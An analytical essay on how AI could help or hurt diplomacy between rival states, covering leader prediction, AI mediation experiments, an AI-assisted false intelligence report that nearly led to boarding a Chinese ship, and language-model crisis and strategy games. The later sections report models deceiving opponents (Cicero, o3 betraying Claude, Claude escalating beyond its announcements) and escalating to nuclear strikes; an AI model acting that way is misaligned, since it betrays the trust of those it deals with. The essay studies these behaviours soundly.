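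McMahon's own objection is that leaders would try to stop others from learning to predict them. They might restrict access to data that would help a rival's model, including records of possible future leaders, or fill the public record with noise. They might also accept a loss in a trade deal or a battle for a later gain that the model would miss, or take advice from AI systems whose plans nobody can understand. McMahon compares this to Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, in which aliens watch everything on Earth and humanity gives a few people the power to carry out plans known only to themselves. He writes that the result might be a cautious world of predictable moves or one of erratic moves with high stakes.

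He does not say which is more likely. The worry seems sound for rivals who expect to fight, but the noise would hurt even a government with nothing to hide, because noise meant to confuse an enemy's model also confuses a neighbour who only wants reassurance. In the naval case, a defence minister who suspected that the other side had an avatar of him might occasionally respond strangely to an exercise to make the avatar less accurate, which is the kind of response the notice was supposed to prevent.

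Accurate predictions could be dangerous too. *Automatic Diplomatic* argues that if China could simulate American leaders well, it could attack Taiwan when their response would be weakest.

### Watching what the rival does

Sticher expects AI to give decision-makers better and more relevant information about what their adversaries are doing and what they intend. This would change how states deal with one another, because uncertainty shapes so much of international politics. Sticher thinks the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from this slower change.

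AI would turn material such as satellite images, intercepted messages, news and social media into a summary, a warning or an estimate. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in the same New York Times report that better models had helped the agency's staff cope with the mass of public information, and that new tools also helped with secretly acquired material.

In the naval case, the rival's analysts could use AI to look for ammunition, fuel and field hospitals on the move. An invasion needs these in larger quantities than ten days of drills do. If the analysts don't find those quantities, they have a better reason to relax than the notice gives them, because the evidence comes from what the fleet is doing.

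A state's intentions are harder to infer than its actions are to observe. *The Illusion of Transparency*, on surveillance in modern war, argues that raw data is not yet intelligence and that understanding what an adversary intends remains the hard part. In Ukraine, for example, McMahon observes that technology gave both armies such a good view of the battlefield that feints and breakthroughs became harder. The fighting continued even though each side could see what the other was doing.

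AI could perhaps help most with predicting when a conflict will start. Dialogue Action says that human analysts are often bad at this, though good at listing what makes a conflict likely, and that models combining many kinds of data might do better. It also warns that policymakers may not act on a better forecast. A forecast also has to be quite accurate before it should change anyone's mind. In the bargaining example with the weak and the strong state, a report that was right less than 70% of the time did not change the risk of war. A rival could use AI to plant false evidence and push a good system's accuracy below such a threshold.

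### Showing neighbours what a policy would do

States sometimes fear the consequences of a neighbour's plans more than its motives. In *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Ngô Di Lân gives the example of the Funan Techo canal, which Cambodia proposed to build. Countries that share the lower Mekong worried about the canal's effect on the river. Lân suggests that Cambodian leaders could share a realistic AI-powered visualization showing that the project would do little harm to the ecosystem downstream. The AI would generate it from the plans and river data, and the neighbours would have less reason to fear the worst.

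Lân expects governments to need such tools because AI will make reassurance harder. As states make decisions faster, their assurances will go out of date sooner. Their decisions will also be harder for other states to interpret if opaque systems help make them.

Cambodia wants the canal, so it has a reason to choose assumptions that favour it. Whoever makes the film decides how much water the canal takes in a dry year, how many ships use it and which species count, and can make a realistic film from any of these choices. Realism might even do harm by making a doubtful assumption look like an observation. Vietnam would learn much more from the model and the data behind it, because Vietnamese engineers could change the assumptions and run the model again.

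Dialogue Action suggests something close to this for parties to a conflict. They could agree on the design of a joint forecasting tool and give both sides full access to the data, and building it might create some trust. This seems realistic for a canal, because Cambodia gives away little by showing how the water flows, but less so for a navy's war plans, which are much more sensitive.

*Automatic Diplomatic* applies the idea to war. Suppose India were considering annexing all of Kashmir and its simulation indicated that it would almost certainly win. India could show Pakistan the results, Pakistan could check them with its own system, and the two might settle on terms that left both better off than a war. In Fearon's terms, the simulation would reveal private information about strength. The strongest objection, which the essay itself raises, is that there might have been no war without the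 simulation, because uncertainty would have kept India cautious. Pakistan would also have to wonder whether India had adjusted the model before sharing it.

### A mediator that belongs to neither side

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagined a machine that would find terms both rivals could accept. Google DeepMind researchers built a much more limited system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

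Each group of about five people considered a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants wrote down their opinions privately and never spoke to each other. One language model then wrote many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A simulated election based on those predictions selected the top statements. The participants ranked these, criticized the winner in writing, and received revised statements made in the same way.

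In one experiment with 75 groups, an extra member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the AI. In one set of groups, the proportion in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

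Groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator wrote the better statement, which suggests that private consultation through a go-between explains much of the effect. When a representative sample of 200 people tried the AI system, opinions shifted on several subjects but not on Brexit. The system used a language model from 2022, so its narrow win over amateur mediators is weak evidence of what today's systems could do. The Brexit result is more worrying for diplomacy because rival governments, like people divided over Brexit, took sides long ago.

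Konya and colleagues tried related methods on people separated by a war. More than 100 peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024, in three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The groups first held separate dialogues to build some trust, then a joint one. The main method scored each statement by its support in the group that agreed with it least. If 95% of one group and 40% of another agreed with a statement, it scored 40, so a large group could not outvote a small one. Language models turned the most widely supported statements into clear text, representatives of each side reviewed it, and everybody voted.

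Every final statement won at least 84% support in each group. All three groups ranked the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. This was an achievement at a time when many people doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. But the participants all worked in peacebuilding, and Konya and colleagues warn against treating their views as those of Israelis or Palestinians in general. The participants also had no power to order a ceasefire.

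In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation with less willing participants. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with an angry customer, who was played by a language model. They argued about a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Some had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

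The AI mediator reduced negative emotion in sellers' messages from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators had no clear effect. It also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. Somebody still walked away in 47% of its disputes, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

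Weaker evidence suggested that the AI mediator led to better deals than the human one when the two sides had different priorities. For example, a customer who mainly wants a refund can reach a deal with a seller who mainly wants a bad review removed. Beijing and Washington could make similar trades over tariffs and farm exports, but this would be much harder over Taiwan, where both care intensely about the same thing.

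The mediators in this experiment could also see how many points each side gave to each issue, an advantage no diplomat has. For a government, that list is the private information central to bargaining theory. A government would hesitate to show the list to a machine that its rival also used, and if it did share one, it would be tempted to falsify it.

Tessler and colleagues say that people who use their system must be willing to contribute in good faith. But foreign ministries often exaggerate their opening positions, and a system that took those positions at face value might propose a compromise between one side's bluff and the other side's honest view. Participants in these experiments also gave nothing up by endorsing a statement about the voting age. A government that accepts a statement about a disputed strait may lose allies or an election, and it still has to judge whether its rival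 will keep the bargain.

Another difficulty is deciding how to count votes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics of the Habermas Machine, including Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's goal and its way of combining opinions carry political values. Between states, for example, one vote per person would let China outvote the United States about four to one, while one vote per government would give them equal weight.

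Tessler and others later conceded in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that a text everyone accepts may not be enough to resolve a conflict. Trust and empathy may matter more, and people have little chance to build them if they never meet. The newer *Habermolt* (2026) reduces personal contact even further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take so much time.

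Rivals would also have to agree on whose model to use. Dialogue Action notes that most language models come from the United States and were trained mainly on Western sources, and expects parties to a conflict to start asking "which AI?". One of its suggestions is to put the same question to several models trained on different material and have the parties examine the answers together. No model would then need to be neutral, as long as both sides found the comparison useful.

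### What ministries and mediators use now

Most AI tools now used in diplomacy do office work. The State Department uses AI to summarize and translate diplomatic cables, according to RSIS's *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Slunkin describes a British Foreign Office system that answers routine emails about lost passports and marriage documents with draft replies that officers approve or edit. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to read consular announcements.

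Mediators have gone a little further. Since 2020, the United Nations has held more than 60 large online dialogues on Remesh, the platform that Konya, who works at Remesh, used with colleagues. During Libya's peace process, up to 1,000 people at a time answered questions about security and elections from their phones, and the software showed where they agreed. Negotiators learned what the public wanted, which is useful in a civil war but does little to reveal a foreign rival's plans. The CIA's virtual leaders come closer to doing that, but they serve only one side, and none of these tools carries messages between hostile governments.

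The more ambitious tools, such as Slunkin's virtual twin of a foreign negotiator and models that would detect deceit in a counterpart's face during talks, are still proposals. Dialogue Action suggests a more modest tool that may be more useful, an AI system that lets both sides search the same archive of past negotiations. Talks over Cyprus have gone on for some 60 years, and the records are now so unwieldy that myths can grow up about what the parties once agreed. A shared archive could settle some of those arguments without anyone having to guess the other side's intentions. Someone would still have to pay for the tools and control them. Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, warn that powerful actors may use AI in peace processes to advance their own interests and so undermine trust in them.

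Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "solutionism" for the belief that machine learning can solve any problem if it has enough data. He warned against it at a 2023 meeting covered in the World Economic Forum's *We need to move beyond the idea that AI is the solution* (2023). Russell was talking about AI in general, and his example was software that sorts emergency patients in a hospital. He said computer scientists ask whether the software is good at sorting, when they should ask whether the emergency room works better or worse with it. RSIS applies the warning to diplomacy, recalling that the opening between the United States and China in the 1970s relied heavily on the rapport between Kissinger and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai.

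The answer to Russell's question depends on the task. David Lammy, as Britain's foreign secretary, said that "diplomacy needs machine speed", and he is surely right about a notice of an exercise that starts tomorrow. For peace settlements, however, Dialogue Action warns that a process that moves too fast can produce an agreement that the parties are not ready to accept or cannot win support for at home, and that its collapse can leave them trusting each other less than before.

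## How could AI make states misread each other?

Haste can also do harm in intelligence work. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources.

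The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, started with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that this intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the chatbot's conclusions in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent the report to others in the military.

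The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to a CNN extract quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

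One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear parts, misread an ambiguous entry or relied on a bad intercept. The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited in the Gulf for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection that China had agreed to.

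Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the AFP news agency. Three senior Democratic senators then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The material the senators released did not independently establish the reported AI failure, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

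*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted scholars who wanted the two countries to work together on AI safety. It was not an official statement. A week after CNN's report, the two governments agreed on an incident channel for telling each other about dangerous events.

### Invented facts

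Researchers call a confident false statement by a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of language models encourage hallucination. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. The paper proposes deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

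OpenAI published figures for two of its models alongside the paper. The models answered similar shares of factual questions correctly, 24% and 22%. The first almost never declined to answer and was wrong on 75% of the questions, while the second declined 52% and was wrong on 26%. Newer models have replaced both, but they too can either guess or decline when they are unsure. A navy often can't tell from a manifest what is in a container, and a chatbot that says so is more useful to it than one that makes its best guess.

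An invented fact can also appear to have independent confirmation. If the report on the Chinese ship had stayed in a database, another analyst's chatbot might have found it and cited it as a second source. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It happened long before AI, but it becomes more likely when software both writes and searches the reports.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

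Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured it among 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half, whose recommendations were sound.

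Training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice and does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. Intelligence analysts may also be warier than doctors, since some spend their careers looking for deception.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to do a military task, identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A military that has just given chatbots to thousands of staff probably has many people in the middle group, though the study's participants were members of the public who faced no real military decisions.

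In the case of the Chinese ship, automation bias might explain why the analyst believed the chatbot, but not why commanders believed the report, because officials apparently learned only at the end that AI had helped to write it. Schuler observes that the familiar format seems to have made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Officers trust that format because people have normally done work such as comparing sources and stating how confident they are before filling it in, but AI can now produce the format without that work. If reports labeled the passages that came from a chatbot, commanders would at least know which ones to check first.

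### Forged evidence

An enemy can also create false evidence on purpose. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), the operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

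The denials are evidence that the claims reached many people, but not that any government believed them. At the same time, OpenAI exposed an Iranian campaign that had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. But the campaign's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

Forgers have misled governments without AI. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's inspectors soon found they were fakes. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. A language model could help a forger avoid mistakes like that and could produce many consistent supporting documents with little extra effort.

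A government can act on a forgery without believing it. In May 2017, hackers posted fake, inflammatory remarks by the emir of Qatar on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar denied the remarks within hours, but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others treated them as real and broke off relations less than two weeks later. These states had quarrelled with Qatar for years, so the forgery was probably more of a pretext than a cause, and better detection software would not have helped much.

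Convincing forgeries also make true evidence easier to dismiss, which Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, call the liar's dividend. This matters when a state wants to reassure a rival, because an intercepted message can be more persuasive than a public promise, as the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador might have been in the 1870s. If the rival's analysts know that anyone could have forged the message, they will learn less from it, even when it is genuine and peaceful.

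Governments have defences against forgeries that the public lacks. They can check a document against satellite images, other intercepts and their own diplomats' reports, or telephone the other side. A leader can also respond quickly, as President Zelensky did in March 2022 when a fake video showed him telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. He released his own video the same day, and the fake had no visible effect on the war. But the fake was crude, and Ukraine had warned people to expect something like it. A good forgery of a private order to a general would be harder to disprove, because the general's government would have to reveal real orders.

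### Faster than anyone can check

AI can speed up everything except checking, which still takes time. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the Iran war, helping American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. American forces also struck a school, using coordinates that Central Command had reportedly drawn up from old intelligence that did not show the school. A central question in the inquiries that followed was whether a person had verified the target.

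The rate alone does not rule out human checks. In one day, a hundred people on duty around the clock could have spent 2.4 hours on each of 1,000 targets, and planners could have examined many of them before the war began. But the military has to employ enough people to do this. The Decoder's *the us military used ai to pick thousands of targets* reports the views of Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI. Shanahan sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also says that targeting declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

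A state would have less time to check a warning of attack by a great power. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

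Petrov could doubt the computer because his knowledge of American strategy came from outside the system. A modern system might combine satellite data, radar and a theory of American strategy into a single estimate. That would improve on the Soviet system if the inputs were sound, but if they were not, an officer in Petrov's place would have less independent evidence to check the estimate against.

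Fear of falling behind makes it hard for one side to slow down alone. American officials told CNN that the country must not lag in adopting AI in case it had to fight China. Schuler reports that different parts of the US military and intelligence services use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. If Chinese commanders expect the Americans to act within minutes of an alarm, they have reason to shorten their own checks, even if both sides would prefer to take an hour.

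### Was it meant?

Suppose a Chinese drone boat, steered partly by software, crosses in front of an American destroyer and forces it to turn. An officer may have ordered the move, the software may have produced it within rules a commander had approved, or a fault or a hacker may have caused it. The Americans can see the boat's path but not the cause, and each cause calls for a different response. They may already wonder whether a Chinese leader is acting erratically to be unpredictable, and now they also have to wonder whether a leader was involved in the decision at all.

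Beijing could explain that the software failed, but it could say the same if it had acted deliberately. The United States had this problem in May 1999, when an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington apologized and explained that it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Chinese officials rejected the explanation because they found it hard to believe that such a capable military could make so simple a mistake. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts.

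A state could make the excuse more credible by accepting a disadvantage to itself. It could withdraw every boat of that type from the area until engineers had found the fault, or let the other side examine the boat's records. Navies will be reluctant to share the records, because these would also show how to defeat the boat.

Doubt about whether a person or software made a decision can weaken warnings as well as apologies. When a president sends ships towards a crisis, a rival can see that a person chose to take the risk. It learns less if software might have moved the ships. In a RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had, a signal that an opponent could easily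 miss. One game with a small group of experts cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis.

Sometimes, though, doubt about whether an act was deliberate gives a leader a way to avoid a fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and openly took responsibility. President Trump nevertheless suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake. He also stressed that nobody had been aboard, and that night he cancelled a retaliatory strike he had approved. An AI system known to make mistakes could give governments more excuses of this kind. Such excuses would help only governments that wanted to avoid a fight, and a government that wanted to test its rival could use the same excuse repeatedly.

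### Compared with what?

Defenders of military AI can fairly answer that a person caught the error about the Chinese ship, and that people make terrible mistakes without any AI. In Belgrade, a CIA officer tried to locate the arms agency from its street address by comparing the numbering on nearby streets, and got it wrong. The databases that should have protected the embassy still listed its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to warn others, but the attack went ahead.

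In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission found in 2005 that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. On biological weapons they had relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who made up his story. AI might have helped by tracing many reports back to this one man. It might equally have summarized the agencies' files and repeated their assumption that Saddam Hussein must be hiding something.

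People still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet returning from a mission. *Five Minutes of Chaos: How the Navy Shot Down Its Own Jet* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that a data link had been down for about three hours and that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They wrongly assumed that the link and the system for recognizing friendly aircraft were working. This resembles automation bias, though the equipment was much simpler than a chatbot.

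These cases make it unreasonable to demand that AI never make mistakes, but they don't show that it makes fewer. The last-minute discovery about the Chinese ship is less reassuring than it looks, because catching an error that late may depend largely on luck, and the public doesn't know how many false reports went uncaught.

Even a correct error rate is easy to misinterpret, because the number of false alarms also depends on how many ships analysts examine. In an invented example, analysts working alone examine 500 manifests a month and wrongly accuse 2% of innocent ships, which makes about 10 false alarms. With AI, they examine 10,000 manifests and wrongly accuse 1%, which makes about 100. They are half as likely to accuse any given innocent ship, but they produce ten times as many false alarms. If senior officers used to catch 90% of the false alarms, one a month got through. To keep it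 at one, they now have to catch 99%, with ten times the workload and perhaps more trust in the reports. However, the analysts will also find many more of the ships that do carry weapons parts.

A useful comparison would therefore give the same raw intelligence to teams with and without AI, under the same deadlines and with the usual supervisors. It would count false alarms and missed threats separately, and record how many of each the supervisors caught and how late. The researchers would need cases whose answers are known but which are absent from the model's training data, so Belgrade and Iraq would be unsuitable. They would also need a great many cases, because even 3,000 reports without a dangerous error would show, with 95% confidence, only that a team's rate of such errors is below about one in 1,000.

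No government has published such a comparison. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides close to half of one. It checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened, and found that the analysts did very well and that their main fault was too little confidence. But most of those forecasts had nothing to do with boarding a ship within hours. American inspectors general might be able to make a better comparison if they get the access that the senators requested. Parts of the US military adopted different AI tools under different rules, so military files may already contain reports on similar questions by analysts who used a chatbot and analysts who did not.

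## What happens when language models negotiate and face crises?

Military files remain closed to researchers, but they can watch language models act as states in games. Though crude, these games are relevant to two assumptions behind the hope that AI could ease great-power rivalry through diplomacy. One is that messages calm a rival, and the other is that a machine can predict the other side's next move.

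### Early games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret, and no rule holds them to their promises. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system in which a planning program chose the moves and a language model wrote messages to fit them. In 40 games against 82 people in an online league, it scored more than double the average. Meta had designed it to be honest about its current plan, but the plan could change after it sent a message. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2024), describe a game in which Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea and then promised England protection there.

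Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), describes software that lets language models play without such training and exchange messages with other players, and reports that larger models play best. In one game that Duffy's team made public, OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to desert an ally by offering a four-way draw, which the game did not allow. It then betrayed Claude and won.

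In an earlier crisis-game study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run eight invented nations for 14 turns. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training justified one strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody uses those models for serious work any more, and later studies have tried to find out what makes models escalate.

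### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the security dilemma to two choices. In each period, two players simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The instructions rank attacking a passive rival as the best outcome, followed by peace, then an attack by both sides, with doing nothing while the rival attacks as the worst. The players do not know how long the game will last, though the software stops it after ten periods.

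Four models each played 20 games under these rules and 20 more under each of three variations, in which they could send public messages, faced two rivals instead of one, or knew the game would last exactly ten periods. The table shows how many of the 320 games ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | With messages | Three players | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
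| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

The models that attacked often gave caution as their reason. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is true under these rules. Sonnet described an attack as giving up a stream of good future results for a single better one. Both readings are possible because the instructions don't specify whether results add up from one period to the next. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If points add up, two peaceful periods are worth more than a successful surprise attack, but if only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the rival does. War also does no damage here beyond its place in the ranking, so the 65% is weak evidence of how often a model would choose a war that destroyed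 something.

Chupilkin warns against treating these explanations as evidence of how a model thinks. The required answer format also lists the action before the reasoning, so a model may have written its reasons after choosing the action.

Messages seem to have prevented a third of the wars, but the timing does not fit Chupilkin's explanation, which is signalling and reciprocity. Players saw a rival's message only in the next period, so they made their first choices without having read any. Yet 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 in the games with messages, so the whole difference of 18 wars arose before any message had arrived. Of the games still at peace after the first period, one of 29 without messages later ended in war, as did one of 47 with them.

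Something in the set-up must have made the models attack less. They may have predicted that later talks would keep the peace, making an early attack less worthwhile. Or the mere mention of a public channel may have made the game seem friendlier. Chupilkin could distinguish between these explanations by announcing a channel and then delivering blank messages. Peaceful players also benefited less than the war rate suggests. Games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but those in which one side attacked a passive rival went from 25 to 27.

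After play began, some models proposed rules. GPT-5 suggested that a player wanting to end the peace should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Nothing enforced this rule, and a player who followed it would lose the advantage of surprise.

Wars were more common with three players than with two, partly because more players means more chances that somebody attacks. If each model had kept attacking at its two-player rate, about 71% of games would have ended in war. In fact 81% did, and most of the excess came from Sonnet, which had never attacked when it faced only one rival.

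When the final period was known in advance, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. In Gemini's output, the reasoning was that both sides will attack in period ten because there is no future left to protect. Since that attack will come whatever happens, there is nothing to protect in period nine either, and so on back to the start. In similar laboratory games, people usually cooperate for a while and cheat near the end. The models followed this textbook reasoning more closely than people do, which is a reason for care when using them to predict what a human leader would do.

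### One short message per round

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models (Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each) play ten-round matches against copies of themselves. In half the matches, each player sent one short, non-binding sentence per round and read the other's before choosing action A or B. The researchers used four games with different incentives and six cover stories, including one about diplomacy between nations. They ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, story and messaging condition, 19,200 in all.

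"Stabilizes" in the title means that players change their action less often from one round to the next. By this measure, a player that always cheats is as stable as one that always cooperates. Messages cut switching from 63.8% of opportunities to 18.9%. With the diplomatic cover story, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and game became clearly more stable and none became clearly less stable.

Cooperation also rose. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games, a player scores more in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Mutual cooperation in this game rose from 42% of rounds to 72%, and mutual cheating fell from 25% to 8%.

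Much of this improvement came from breaking Qwen and Granite's habit of alternating between A and B. Without messages, both models mostly alternated, and 91.5% of Qwen's players changed their action every round. They did this even in a game where A is the better choice whatever the partner does, so fear of the partner cannot explain it. Falcon and Gemma alternated far less. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 70% to 80% for Falcon and from 72% to 82% for Gemma. Those figures are a better guide to how talk might affect a player that already behaves sensibly.

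Even then, the effect of the messages may not come from their content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, replacing the partner's message with irrelevant facts, such as that grass is green, and used the model's probabilities to calculate how often it would switch. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced expected switching about as much as the real message did. For Qwen, the real message reduced it by 12.9 points and the irrelevant text by 7.4.

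The usual theory of cheap talk predicts that messages help most when the players want the same thing, because then neither gains by lying. In the stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does, mutual cooperation rose by 27 points with messages, slightly less than the 30 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by lying. Cooperation in the stag hunt started higher and had less room to improve, but the result still gives no sign that the models trusted messages more when they had better reason to.

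Human players also tend to cooperate more after talking. In the experiment, each model played only against copies of itself, and the instructions barred players from revealing their chosen action in their messages. A foreign ministry would also want to know how the models fare against a partner that sends friendly messages in order to cheat them, which the experiment did not test.

### What they announced and what they did

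In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its rival's move and announced its own. It then chose a move, which could differ from the one it had announced, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side saw the other's announcement only after the turn was over, so announcements could build or damage a reputation but could not warn the other side in time.

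GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its announcements on 75% of turns, Claude's on 72% and Gemini's on 50%. Payne scored every option from −95 to 1,000, hid the scores from the players, and counted a match whenever announcement and action were within 50 points of each other. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so announcing exercises and then invading would count as a match, even though this is the deception a worried neighbour fears.

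Claude's announcements were less reliable when the stakes were higher. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lower levels of escalation, but in the middle range, from nuclear demonstrations to limited nuclear strikes, 70% of its moves went beyond what it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust in order to exploit it. Some of this pattern would appear even if the gaps between announcements and actions were random, because grouping moves by their actual severity puts more of those that exceeded their announcements in the higher groups. But Claude's written reasoning also contains explicit plans to escalate, and its opponents never adjusted to the pattern.

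The models predicted each other's moves fairly well, and Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of its rival's move on 66% of turns. They did worse when a rival changed its habits. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline, because it announced restraint and kept to it, and opponents learned that they could push it. It won six of eight in scenarios with a deadline. Just before losing one of those games to GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that its rival's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", yet it forecast only another threat.

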